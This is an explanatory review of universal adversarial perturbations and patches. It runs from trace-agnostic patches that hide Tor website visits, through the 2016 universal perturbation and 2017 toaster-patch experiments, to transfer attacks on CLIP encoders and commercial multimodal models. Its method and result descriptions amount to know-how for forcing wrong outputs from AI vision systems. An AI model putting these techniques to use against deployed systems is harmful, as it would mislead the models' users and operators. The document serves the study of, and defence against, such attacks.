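# Trace-agnostic adversarial attacks: can a pre-computed pattern fool a classifier on unseen inputs, and how many such patterns exist?

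## What trace-agnostic means, and the two claims to be tested

A trace-agnostic adversarial attack makes a machine-learning classifier mislabel its inputs by adding one fixed pattern to them. The attacker computes the pattern in advance, without seeing those inputs. A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a record of network traffic, one label from a list. Network privacy researchers call the record of a single connection a "trace". Image researchers had the same idea some years earlier and call such patterns "universal" or "image-agnostic".

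The phrase "trace-agnostic" comes from *A Real-time Defense against Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (2021), in which Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues tried to hide which websites a person visits through the anonymity network Tor. They made two claims about patterns that fool a classifier. The first is that a pattern computed from sample connections also works on connections that have not happened yet. The second is that experimenters have found no limit to the number of different patterns that work. Testing the first claim requires fresh inputs, while testing the second requires counting the patterns and measuring how much they differ.

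### Adversarial examples, perturbations and patches

The classifiers are deep neural networks, which use many layers of adjustable weights to turn the numbers that make up an input into a label. Someone who knows the weights can calculate which changes to an input would move the output most. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered in this way so that the classifier mislabels it. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that a model can mislabel a photograph even when the alteration is too small for a person to notice. A targeted attack aims for a wrong label chosen beforehand, which is harder than an untargeted attack, where any wrong label will do.

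The alteration is called the perturbation. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) distinguishes image-specific perturbations, which the attacker computes afresh for every clean input, from image-agnostic ones, where a single perturbation fools the model on most inputs. The usual definition of an image-agnostic perturbation comes from *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016). In this definition, k(x) is the label that the classifier gives to image x. A perturbation v is universal if its size stays below a chosen bound and k(x + v) differs from k(x) for most images x from the distribution of natural images. The fooling rate is the share of images whose label changes.

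That definition requires the perturbation to fool the classifier on most images, not all. It also counts changes of label rather than errors, so an image counts as fooled even if the classifier originally had it wrong and the perturbation moves it to the right label. Studies of network traffic more often report a protection rate, the share of altered traces that the classifier mislabels. A classifier with 98% accuracy gives a protection rate of 2% even with no defense. A 90% fooling rate in an image experiment is therefore not quite the same measure as a 90% protection rate in a traffic experiment.

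A patch is a fixed pattern that replaces part of the input and need not be invisible. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced universal patches with a printed sticker that makes image classifiers return "toaster". In network traffic, a patch is a sequence of dummy packets that the defender inserts among the real ones.

### Why live traffic raises the question

Website fingerprinting means guessing which website a person is visiting from the pattern of their encrypted traffic. Tor encrypts its users' packets and pads them to one size, so an eavesdropper between the user and the network cannot read the pages. The eavesdropper can still record the sequence of packet directions, written as +1 for outgoing and −1 for incoming, and the time between packets. Different websites produce different sequences, so the eavesdropper visits a list of websites, records many traces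 of each, trains a classifier on them and runs it on the victim's trace. Shan and colleagues report that Deep Fingerprinting, a neural network built for this purpose, is over 98% accurate on undefended traces.

This reverses the usual roles. The attacker protects the user, and the eavesdropper wants a robust classifier. Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr (2020) point out in *Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations* that their "adversary" may well be a benign party, such as a Tor relay that alters the traffic passing through it.

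Adversarial examples seem a natural defence, and researchers have tried them, but an ordinary one depends on the whole trace. The trace is complete only once the connection is over, when the eavesdropper has already recorded it unaltered and it is too late to insert packets. Nasr and colleagues explain that a relay is even more constrained than the user, because it does not generate the traffic and has to act on each packet as it passes, without knowing what the next will be. They call a pattern that works under these conditions "blind".

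One workaround would be to reuse a perturbation computed on an old trace for a new visit to the same site. The paper on Mockingbird, an earlier defence that uses adversarial examples, suggested a similar approach. Shan and colleagues tried it with Mockingbird's public code, on ten pairs of traces for each of ten websites. A perturbation computed on one trace gave the other trace 18% protection on average. The test was small, but it left about four visits in five exposed, which is bad enough that the sample size hardly matters. Traces of the same site vary from visit to visit, even for the same user, so a perturbation fitted to one trace mostly fails on the next.

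### The argument for a fixed pattern

The remedy is to fit the pattern to many samples at once. Shan and colleagues take over the objective that Brown and colleagues used for images. Leaving out the details of placement, it reads:

p* = argmin over p of E[ loss( F(apply(p, x)), t ) ]

Here x is a sample input, apply(p, x) is that input with the pattern p in it, F is the classifier and t is the label that the attacker wants. The loss shrinks as the classifier's output approaches t. E is the average over the samples, and argmin gives the pattern with the smallest average loss. A pattern that exploits an oddity of a single sample barely lowers this average, so the search favours patterns that push most of the samples towards t.

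Suppose the search finds a pattern that works on most of the samples. If the samples are typical and new inputs come from the same distribution, the pattern should also work on most new inputs, even though its maker has never seen them.

The formula does not guarantee that the search will succeed, because even the best pattern may fool the classifier on few inputs. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, a 2020 survey by Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, explains the difficulty geometrically. Each input is a point, and the classifier's labels are regions with boundaries between them. A perturbation for one input only has to move one point across its nearest boundary, whereas a universal perturbation has to move nearly all the points across their boundaries with the same shift. In experiments reported in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021), input-specific perturbations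 succeeded on every training example, but universal perturbations of the same size fooled the models on only a fraction. Brown and colleagues likewise needed a much larger patch to work across all images and positions than an untargeted attack needs for one image.

The search chose this pattern from a vast number because it did well on these particular samples, so its success rate on them overstates how well it will do on new inputs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how large the drop can be. For a pattern of n entries, each +1 or −1, and m independent samples, the success rate on new inputs is lower than the rate on the samples by at most √((n ln 2 + 3)/2m), with 95% confidence. For a patch of 1,500 dummy packets, keeping the possible drop within ten percentage points would require about 52,000 sample traces. One of the two collections that Shan and colleagues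 used has 86,000 traces of 95 websites, or roughly 900 per site, and with 900 samples the formula allows a drop of 76 points. Real patterns may do far better than this worst case, but this kind of bound can't guarantee it.

The remaining option is to test the pattern on held-out inputs, meaning inputs that weren't used to compute it. Because the pattern wasn't fitted to these inputs, the share it fools is a fair estimate of the share it would fool in the whole distribution. The uncertainty then depends only on the number of test inputs. Brown and colleagues tested their patches on 400 randomly chosen images at each patch size, which puts the standard error at 2.5 percentage points or less. It is best to report the fooling rates on both the held-out inputs and the inputs used to compute the pattern. For the image classifier GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured a rate of 80.8%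 on the images used to compute the perturbation and 78.9% on held-out images.

A fixed pattern does not depend on the individual input, so the attacker can add it without calculating anything at the moment of use. The attacker still needs several other things to make the pattern.

Making a pattern usually requires samples and a model against which to compute the loss. Nasr and colleagues assume that the adversary has samples from the same distribution as the classifier's training data. This is a mild assumption in website fingerprinting, since anyone can browse the sites and record the traffic. Chaubey and colleagues describe some methods for images that need no samples and work from the model alone. As for the model, Nasr and colleagues begin with full knowledge of the classifier under attack, then drop that assumption and rely on transfer, the tendency of a pattern computed against one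 model to work against another. Shan and colleagues assume from the start that the defender does not know the eavesdropper's classifier and must use a local substitute.

Finally, the distribution of traces has to stay the same. Website content and network behaviour change over time, so Shan and colleagues have the defender recompute patches at intervals and after any large change. Detecting whether patches have become less effective requires traces from a later date, because a held-out test on traces from the same collection period cannot reveal it.

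The breadth of the input distribution also affects how much a success on held-out inputs proves. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wanted one perturbation for natural images of all kinds, across a thousand classes. Shan and colleagues compute each patch for one user and one website, and it has to work on any trace produced when that user visits that site. The patch is trace-agnostic, but its maker knows which website it is for. This task is easier, and a high protection rate on it does not show that one patch could disguise visits to every site.

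The classifier may change as well. An eavesdropper who obtains the patterns can add them to recorded traces, label those traces correctly and train on them. NIST lists this method, called adversarial training, among the most promising protections against adversarial examples. A fixed pattern is useful because it can be reused, but reuse also exposes it to this countermeasure. The second claim matters because a defender who expects retraining will want more patterns.

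### "Unique patches": the wording of the second claim

In explaining why patches suit their purpose, Shan and colleagues write that empirical studies "have not found any limitations in the number of unique patches" that one can compute for any targeted misclassification task. They do not cite or name the studies there, give the largest number of patches anyone has made, or explain how different two patches must be to count as unique. Just before this, they note that a patch is the solution to a constrained optimisation problem, but that does not establish how many patches exist, since such a problem can have one good solution or many.

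The wording comes from the February 2021 preprint. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues presented the work that November at AISec, a workshop on artificial intelligence and security, under a new title, *Patch-based Defenses against Web Fingerprinting Attacks* (2021). The workshop version's abstract gives a protection rate above 94% and contains no claim about the number of patches.

"No limit" cannot be literally true for network traffic. Shan and colleagues round every entry of a finished patch to −1 or +1, so a patch of n packets has at most 2ⁿ versions. For 1,500 packets, which is 30% of a trace of 5,000, that makes more than 10⁴⁵¹. Including shorter patches would not quite double the total. This figure counts every possible sequence, so it does not show how many would fool a classifier. The number of possible images is also finite, because each pixel takes one of a limited number of values. *Multi-attacks*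 (2023) uses a toy model to estimate that the number of separate regions of constant label around a single image is 10 to a power on the order of a hundred. That estimate has no direct bearing on universal patches, but it gives an idea of the scale, which is finite and far beyond any exhaustive search.

The claim makes sense only as a report that every search for another patch has so far found one. Its strength therefore depends on how many searches have been made. Finding ten patches in ten attempts is only weak evidence that a ten-thousandth could be found.

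It depends even more on what "unique" means. If two patches are unique whenever they differ at all, the claim is nearly trivial. A patch of 1,500 packets has 1,500 variants with the direction of one packet reversed, and over a million with two reversed. Most of these variants will presumably work about as well as the original. Shan and colleagues reverse a random fifth of the dummy packets on each visit, which they allow for when computing the patch, and report that this does not weaken the protection.

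A stricter reading requires patches to look different by some measure. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five universal perturbations for GoogLeNet, shuffling the order of the source images each time. They then took the normalised inner product of each pair, which is 1 for two patterns pointing in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. No pair scored above 0.1. This shows real variety, but the measure is lenient because it compares patterns position by position. A fine texture and the same texture moved a few pixels to the left can score close to zero, and the five perturbations did have visibly similar patterns.

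A defender needs patches that differ in effect, so that a classifier trained to resist one is still fooled by another. Even two patches with almost no packets in common might disturb the same internal features of the classifier, and then training against either would make both less effective. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues came close to testing this when they retrained a network on images carrying ten universal perturbations and then computed a new one. It fooled the retrained network on 76.2% of held-out images, compared with 93.7% for the original network, so effective perturbations evidently remained beyond those ten. But they computed the new perturbation against the retrained network itself, and a Tor user has no access to the eavesdropper's retrained classifier. The user's patch has to fool a classifier trained on other patches without having been fitted to that classifier, which is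 a harder test.

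## One perturbation for almost every image: the first universal perturbation experiments

In October 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the first large test of a fixed pattern on unseen inputs. They computed a faint pattern for each of six image classifiers, added it to 50,000 photographs they had not used to compute it, and counted how often the predicted label changed. They also made several different patterns for one network and tried to train another network to resist them, so their paper is relevant to both claims.

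### Building the perturbation

The definition of a universal perturbation given earlier comes down to two conditions, a limit ξ on its size and a fooling rate of at least 1 − δ:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ

P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here k(x) is again the classifier's label for image x, P is the probability over images drawn from the distribution, and δ is the share of images on which the perturbation may fail. If δ is 0.2, the perturbation must change the label of at least four images in five.

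Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the pattern's size in two ways. They limited either its Euclidean length to 2,000, about 4% of the length of a typical image, or the largest change to any single pixel value to 10, on a scale from 0 to 255. A person can hardly see the pattern at either size.

The procedure starts from a blank perturbation and goes through a sample of images one at a time. If the current perturbation already changes an image's label, it skips that image. Otherwise, it finds the smallest extra change that would push the perturbed image across the classifier's nearest boundary, and adds that change to the perturbation. If the sum exceeds the size limit, the procedure replaces it with the closest perturbation within the limit. This trimming can undo earlier successes, so the procedure makes several passes through the sample, stopping once the fooling rate on the sample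 reaches the target.

The procedure stops at the first universal perturbation that meets the target and does not search for the smallest or best one. The result depends on the order of the images, so reshuffling the sample yields a different perturbation.

### Results on images held out

For each network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a sample of 10,000 training images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. They tested on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The table gives the fooling rates under the limit on single pixel values. The last column shows the results of applying each perturbation to the other five networks.

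| Network used to compute the perturbation | Images in the sample | Held-out images | Held-out images, five other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.1% | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.5% | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |

The rates on held-out images are almost the same as those on the sample. The widest gap is 1.9 percentage points, for GoogLeNet. With 50,000 test images, the standard error of each held-out rate is at most 0.2 points. Hoeffding's inequality gives no guarantee here, because for a sample of 10,000 images and a pattern of about 150,000 entries, the formula allows a drop of over 100 points even if each entry could take only two values.

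A perturbation computed from only 500 images still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation images, even though at least half of ImageNet's 1,000 categories had no image in that sample.

These figures settle the first claim for one fairly demanding case, because a single perturbation was applied to test images of a thousand kinds of object. But only the images were held out. The validation photographs came from the same collection as the sample, and the procedure had full access to the network under attack. The paper also shows four mobile phone photographs that the network misclassified when the perturbation was added, but these are illustrations rather than a test.

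### Other networks, and the labels that images fall into

The last column of the table covers attacks made without access to the target network. Over all thirty pairings, the fooling rate ranges from 39.2% to 74.0% and averages about 52%. The four highest rates come from pairs of similar design, VGG-16 with VGG-19 and CaffeNet with VGG-F. Without those four, the average is about 49% and the maximum is 64.0%. An attacker who knew nothing about the target network could therefore expect to fool it on roughly half the images, compared with 78% to 94% with full access.

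Even this test is somewhat favourable to transfer, because all six networks were trained on the same ImageNet categories. It shows that a perturbation can carry over to a different architecture, but leaves open whether it would carry over to a network trained on different data. A Tor user and an eavesdropper would normally have different data, since each collects their own traces.

The changed labels were spread unevenly over the thousand categories. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from category i to category j whenever the perturbation moved most images of category i to label j. The arrows formed separate clusters, and within each cluster nearly all of them pointed to one label, which the researchers call a "dominant label". These labels emerged from the procedure, since the researchers had not specified any particular wrong label as a target.

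They hypothesize that dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, so a shift in almost any useful direction moves an image into one of them. If so, an untargeted universal perturbation behaves much like a targeted one, except that nobody chose the target. This is also a first reason for caution in counting distinct perturbations, since two that look different may send images to the same few labels.

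### Five perturbations and a retraining test

The only direct evidence of how many universal perturbations exist is the five GoogLeNet perturbations described earlier, whose inner products never exceeded 0.1. Five successes in five attempts show that the perturbation is not unique, but they are far from enough to show that the number has no limit.

The retraining test gives better evidence on whether perturbations differ in effect. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F for five more passes through its training data, with a 50% chance that each image carried one of the ten perturbations. The fooling rate of a newly computed perturbation fell from 93.7% to 76.2%. They then repeated the process with ten perturbations computed for the retrained network, and the next new perturbation had a fooling rate of 80.0%. Further rounds never brought the rate below 76.2%.

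New perturbations kept turning up no matter how many rounds of training the network had been through. This seems to be good evidence that many exist, but two details of the method weaken it.

The first, given in a footnote, is that during retraining the researchers scaled each perturbation down, image by image, to the smallest size that still changed the label, because they found this reduced overfitting. They therefore retrained the network on borderline cases and then tested it against a new perturbation at full strength.

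Each round also used a new pool of perturbations. The second round trained on ten perturbations fitted to the retrained network, with no mention of keeping the first ten. A network trained this way may lose its resistance to the old perturbations as it gains resistance to the new ones. If so, a long series of successful perturbations might contain few distinct ones, because the search could be returning to weaknesses that an earlier round had fixed.

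### Why one shift works on so many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for an explanation in the shape of the classifier's boundaries. For any image, the smallest change that alters its label points toward the nearest boundary and meets it at a right angle. This direction is called the normal.

The normals at different images must have something in common. If they were unrelated, no common shift could do much better than random noise, which needs a Euclidean length of about 20,000 to change the label of a typical ImageNet picture. The universal perturbations work at a tenth of that length.

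To find out what, the researchers collected the normals for CaffeNet at many validation images and computed the singular values of the resulting matrix. These numbers measure how much of the collection lies along each of a series of perpendicular directions, arranged from the most important to the least. For random directions the values decline slowly. For CaffeNet they fell quickly, which means that most of the normals lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image itself. (A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few chosen directions, as a flat sheet is within a room.)

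They then tested whether this subspace matters for fooling the network. They took a random combination of the first 100 directions, scaled it to length 2,000, and added it to images they had not used to find those directions. It changed the network's label for nearly 38% of them. An unrestricted random vector of the same length fooled the network on 10% of images, and the perturbation from the full procedure fooled it on 85%.

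A random direction within the subspace spanned by 100 directions, out of about 150,000, therefore has almost four times the effect of noise, but still far less than the procedure's perturbation. The 2016 paper attributed the remaining gap to the procedure choosing its direction within the subspace instead of picking one at random.

Seven months later, the same group found that this explanation was incomplete. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) compared a model with flat boundaries to one with curved boundaries. If a boundary curves towards the image, a shift that isn't aimed straight at it reaches it sooner than it would reach a flat one. The group therefore looked for directions in which the boundary curves this way near many images at once.

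They tested a small network, LeNet, on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. They found the shared curved directions from only 100 images, and random vectors from this subspace fooled the network on nearly 85% of validation images. The 2016 procedure needed at least 2,000 images to reach about the same rate. Random vectors from the subspace of normals did much worse. The curved directions also overlapped between LeNet and a second network with a different design, which would explain why perturbations transfer between networks.

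Once someone has the subspace, they can generate a new universal perturbation with a single random draw, and the vectors drawn in this experiment again had inner products below 0.1. In that sense, there is no limit to how many exist. But they all lie in the same 100-dimensional subspace, which has at most 100 mutually perpendicular directions.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues thought their retraining had failed because universal perturbations are so varied that a network that resists some directions in the subspace remains vulnerable to others. They concluded that a robust classifier would need to suppress the whole subspace, which would presumably stop the infinitely many perturbations from working all at once.

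### Two perpendicular shifts with the same effect

A low inner product does not prove that two perturbations differ in effect, as a made-up example shows. Each input has two coordinates, and a linear classifier uses only the first, called the score. It assigns label A when the score is 0 or more and label B when the score is negative. All the inputs have scores between 0 and 2, so they all get label A.

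The shift (−2.5, 2.5) moves every score into the range from −2.5 to −0.5, and every label flips to B. The shift (−2.5, −2.5) does exactly the same. Their inner product is

(−2.5)(−2.5) + (2.5)(−2.5) = 6.25 − 6.25 = 0

so by this measure the two have nothing in common. Yet the −2.5 in the first coordinate does all the work in both of them, and the second coordinate does none. If the classifier's owner lowered the threshold from 0 to −3, both shifts would fail together.

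Adding coordinates makes this worse. With four coordinates, of which the classifier still reads only the first, these four shifts all flip every label:

(−2.5, −2.5, −2.5, −2.5)
(−2.5, 2.5, −2.5, 2.5)
(−2.5, −2.5, 2.5, 2.5)
(−2.5, 2.5, 2.5, −2.5)

Any two of these shifts have an inner product of zero, and doubling the number of coordinates doubles the number of shifts. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, and 131,072 of those are enough for 131,072 mutually perpendicular shifts. None of them changes any coordinate by more than 2.5. They all exploit the same weakness, so one change to the threshold would defeat them all, but a researcher who counted patterns by inner product would report over a hundred thousand.

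The measured limit of 0.1 is looser than the zero in this example. Two unrelated random patterns the size of a GoogLeNet input would typically have an inner product of around 0.003. Two patterns have an inner product of 0.1 if a tenth of each one's squared length lies in a shared component and the rest is unrelated, so the limit still allows the patterns to have a substantial part in common.

The example is extreme because all its inputs lie on one side of the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that when a linear classifier has two labels and equal numbers of inputs on each side, a single shift can fool only half of them, because it moves the other half further from the boundary. Deep networks have many labels and curved boundaries, and the subspace experiments suggest that they have dozens of usable directions or more, rather than one. The number of perturbations that differ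 in effect could lie anywhere between those extremes, and an inner product cannot determine it. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* gives some reason to suspect the lower end for targeted perturbations, which looked alike even under a penalty for similarity. Later researchers trained networks to generate perturbations in bulk, which allows larger counts.

### A classifier that keeps every perturbation

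If the usable directions are limited, a classifier that keeps training against all the perturbations found so far should eventually have few weaknesses left. Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier this way in *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, treating training as a game between the classifier and a "conman". In each round, the conman computes a new universal perturbation against the current classifier and adds it to a pool. The classifier then trains on images altered with perturbations from the whole pool. This approach comes from fictitious play, a game theory method in which each player responds to all of the opponent's past moves.

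After each round, Pérolat and colleagues measured the classifier's accuracy under the newest perturbation, before the classifier had trained on it. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny photographs in 100 categories, this accuracy was close to the accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, where they allowed perturbations twice as large, the method still gave resistance, while ordinary adversarial training, with a fresh perturbation for each image, gave none. The method slightly lowered accuracy on clean images. It also improved resistance to patches on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

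This result differs greatly from the 76.2% and 80.0% in the first retraining test. The growing pool may not explain the whole difference, because the newer experiment also used different networks, a different length of training and full-strength perturbations. Still, it shows that resistance to a few perturbations can extend to new ones, which would not happen if every new perturbation exploited a separate weakness.

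The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to stay ahead of a classifier by switching patterns. Each new perturbation was fitted to the classifier it faced, and it still had little effect. A defender who cannot see the eavesdropper's classifier has a harder task. An important reservation is that the new perturbations came from the same search method as those in the pool. A different method might have found perturbations that fooled the classifier.

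### Universal perturbations on newer models

The six networks in the 2016 experiments date from 2015 or earlier. Many newer systems instead use a CLIP encoder to process images. The CLIP method trains on pairs of images and captions from the web, so that an image and its caption receive similar lists of numbers. To classify a photograph, the system compares the photograph's list with the lists for phrases such as "an image of a ship" and picks the closest.

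Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, computed a single perturbation against a collection of 64 CLIP encoders and tested it on nine others. They let each pixel value change by at most 12 on the 0 to 255 scale, slightly more than in 2016. The perturbation removed 63.4% of the encoders' accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 75.6% over eight image collections, seven of which were not used to compute it. These are relative losses, not fooling rates, so an encoder that labelled 70% of clean images correctly would drop to about 26% after a loss of 63.4%.

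This test held out more than the first. The images, the encoders and most of the collections were new, and some of the encoders had been trained on different data. Success depended heavily on the number of encoders used to compute the perturbation. The loss on ImageNet was 31.2% with one encoder, 56.0% with 16 and 62.8% with 32, but doubling again to 64 added less than a percentage point. The choice of sample images mattered far less. When Huang and colleagues replaced ImageNet with another collection in the 16-encoder version, the average loss fell only from 69.2% to 65.4%.

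Perturbations made for the older kind of network work less well on these models. One computed from GoogLeNet by a later method reduced the CLIP encoders' ImageNet accuracy by 27.0%. The difference is partly due to architecture. The 2016 networks were all convolutional, meaning they scan an image with small filters, whereas many newer ones are transformers, which divide the image into squares and relate the squares to one another. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations computed on convolutional encoders transferred poorly to transformers, although those computed on transformers did transfer to convolutional encoders. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) likewise cites several recent studies on the limits of convolutional perturbations against transformers. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language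 Models* (2026) reports that transfer between image-text models is also still limited in some settings, particularly when the perturbation has to be very faint.

Dominant labels have persisted, at least in part, as models have changed. Huang and colleagues recorded the labels that one of OpenAI's CLIP encoders gave to images altered by their untargeted perturbation. On CIFAR-100, the encoder labelled 99.2% of the altered images "ray", the fish. On CIFAR-10, it labelled 87.6% of them as ships. On the scene dataset SUN397, the most common label was "cheese factory", with 30.7%. On ImageNet, the most common label, "jay", accounted for only 18.0%, and the next for 3.4%. The perturbation looks like a row of buildings to a person, so its appearance doesn't indicate which label the encoder will assign.

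The perturbation also affected models that answer in sentences. On a standard captioning test, four open models that combine an image encoder with a language model lost between 28.6% and 64.1% of their score, although none of them had been used to compute the perturbation.

Commercial models are harder to attack because outsiders cannot inspect their weights, and forcing a specific wrong answer is harder than causing any wrong answer. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to force specific wrong answers from commercial models. For each of 100 target pictures, they computed one perturbation from 20 photographs, added it to 30 other photographs and asked the model for a caption. The attack succeeded on 61.7% of the new photographs with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 56.7% with Google's Gemini-2.0 and 15.9%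 with Anthropic's Claude.

The definition of success is lenient. An attack succeeds if an automatic judge rates the caption's similarity to the target picture's caption above 0.3 on a scale up to 1. On GPT-4o, just over half of the captions contained at least one of the target's three keywords, and only 9.9% contained all three. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.0 were also no longer their makers' newest models when the paper came out in January 2026.

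The same experiments show why the held-out test matters. Lu and colleagues varied the number of photographs used to fit each perturbation. On GPT-4o, perturbations fitted to two photographs had a 95% success rate on those two and 9% on new ones. With five photographs the rates were 98% and 27%, with ten they were 87% and 42.3%, and with twenty they were 85.5% and 61.7%. The gap at twenty photographs was still 24 points, whereas in the 2016 experiments, which used 10,000, it never exceeded 2.4 points. A rival method that fits the perturbation to a single photograph reached 93.0% on the photographs it was fitted to and 3.3% on others, much as a perturbation fitted to one Tor trace mostly failed on the next.

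Adversarial training gives newer models considerable protection, but only against some kinds of pattern. Huang and colleagues tested their universal perturbation on two CLIP encoders that other researchers had trained to resist changes of at most 2 per pixel value. The average loss of accuracy was only 13.4% on one and 6.6% on the other. The training had used a different perturbation for each image, yet it also protected the encoders against a universal one six times as large. With universal patches, the losses were 96.2% and 95.8%, practically the same as for encoders without such training. The patches were a stronger attack because their size had no fixed limit. Even so, a classifier trained to resist one kind of pattern was still fooled by the other, and in this sense the two kinds are distinct in effect. The experiment did not establish how many distinct patterns exist within either kind.

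## The 2017 printed patch that makes a classifier see a toaster

An attacker can use the toaster sticker that Brown and colleagues printed in December 2017 by placing it somewhere in front of the camera. This makes it more practical than a whole-image perturbation, which has to change every pixel and so requires access to the image file.

### Averaging over what the attacker does not know

Someone who leaves a sticker on a table doesn't know what else will be in the photograph, where in the frame the sticker will appear, or how far away the camera will be and at what angle. Brown and colleagues therefore searched for the patch that does best on average over all of these:

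p* = argmax over p of E[ log Pr( t | A(p, x, l, r) ) ]

This is the objective given earlier for network traffic, except that it restores the details of placement and maximises a log probability instead of minimising a loss. The variable l is a location in the image x, and r is a transformation, such as a rotation or a change of scale. The operator A applies r to the patch and pastes the result into x at l, and Pr is the probability that the classifier then gives to the target label t.

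Averaging over images means the attacker doesn't need to know the scene. Averaging over locations does the same for the sticker's position in the frame, and averaging over transformations does it for the camera's distance and tilt. The idea of averaging over transformations came from Athalye and colleagues, who had used it to make 3D-printed objects that classifiers mislabel from many angles. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) explains that ordinary adversarial noise loses its effect when the camera angle, rotation or lighting changes.

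In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) tested what happens without the averages by fitting each small patch to one image and one location. Shifting such a patch by one pixel made the classifier return to the original label with high confidence, and the patch usually failed on other images too. They then fitted new patches to random images and locations. On 100 images not used for fitting, these patches produced the target label with at least 90% confidence at an average of 83% of the possible locations. Both kinds of patch used pixel values outside the range of a real image, so the experiment shows the effect of averaging but not whether such patches would work when printed.

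Averaging protects the patch only against the variations it includes. Brown and colleagues list translation, scaling and rotation but not lighting, and they say the printed sticker works best within 20 degrees of upright. *AdvScene* (2026) adds that averaging helps researchers make a robust patch but doesn't measure how well one fixed patch will work across different views of a real scene.

### New images, new positions and a fifth classifier

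Brown and colleagues used five classifiers trained on ImageNet: Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They fitted one patch to all five jointly, so that they also averaged over models, and tested it on the same five. They also fitted patches to a single classifier. In the hardest test, they fitted a patch to four classifiers and tested it on the fifth. For comparison, they pasted in an ordinary photograph of a toaster. In every test, they placed the patch at a random location in each image.

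The photograph is a control for the possibility that the classifier outputs "toaster" simply because the image now contains one, which would not obviously be an error. The photograph was much less effective than the patches, so their success comes from more than depicting the target.

Brown and colleagues plot the success rates but don't state them in the text. Karmon and colleagues read the plot as showing that a patch must cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time when its maker has access to the classifiers. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, a square patch of that size is about 71 pixels wide.

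Training the patch on four classifiers and testing it on a fifth held out the images, the positions and the classifier at once. No single targeted attack in the 2016 experiments held out as much. But the fifth classifier still had something in common with the other four, because all five were trained on ImageNet. VGG16 and VGG19 also have similar architectures, so a patch tested on one had already been fitted to the other.

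Brown and colleagues say their patches are much larger than a change made for one image. They cite a study in which changing one pixel of a 32-by-32 image, 0.1% of the total, was enough to fool a classifier on most images. That attack was also untargeted and the images were tiny, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fitting the change to each image.

Karmon and colleagues offer a fairer comparison. They tested targeted patches covering 2% of the image on a single network, Inception-v3. Patches fitted to one image and location produced the target label in 91% of attempts, and universal patches placed in the bottom right corner of unseen images succeeded in 89%. The classifier was less confident with the universal patches, reaching 90% confidence in only 43% of attempts, compared with 79% for the individual patches. When they limited the universal patches to valid pixel values, the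 success rate fell from 89% to 74.1%. A patch therefore doesn't need to be huge just to work on any image. Much of the extra size in the 2017 experiments probably comes from other requirements, such as surviving rotation and scaling and fooling several classifiers.

### The banana and the phone app

For the physical demonstration, Brown and colleagues photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it. VGG16 labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. They then put the printed sticker on the table and photographed it again, and VGG16 labelled the new photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. These percentages are the classifier's confidence in two photographs and don't measure how often the patch works. VGG16 was also one of the five classifiers they had used to train the patch.

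Brown and colleagues also tried the sticker on Demitasse, a phone app from another developer. It fooled the app to some extent, but only when it filled a large part of the picture, more than in the banana photograph. They suggest that printing may have weakened the effect, because they had not restricted the patch to colours that a printer reproduces well. This is the paper's only test of a printed and photographed patch on a classifier they did not know, and they give no success rate.

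### Is the patch simply more salient than a real object?

Brown and colleagues attribute the effect to how people train image classifiers. A photograph may contain several things, but the training data count only one label as correct, so the network must learn to pick out the most salient item. The patch, in their view, is far more salient than any real object. They expected that a system that labels each object separately would call the patch a toaster without changing its labels for the rest of the scene. The toaster photograph worked poorly, which fits this explanation.

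Karmon and colleagues tested whether their own patches captured the network's attention. For 2,800 patched images, they calculated which pixels would have to change to undo the mistake. If the patch had captured the network's attention, most of the change should have fallen on the patch. They divided the result into squares the size of the patch and checked whether the square with the most change overlapped the patch. A randomly placed square would overlap a patch in the corner about 2.7% of the time. In six of their eight versions of the test, the squares overlapped less often, at 0.13% to 0.7%, and in the other two they overlapped just over 5% of the time.

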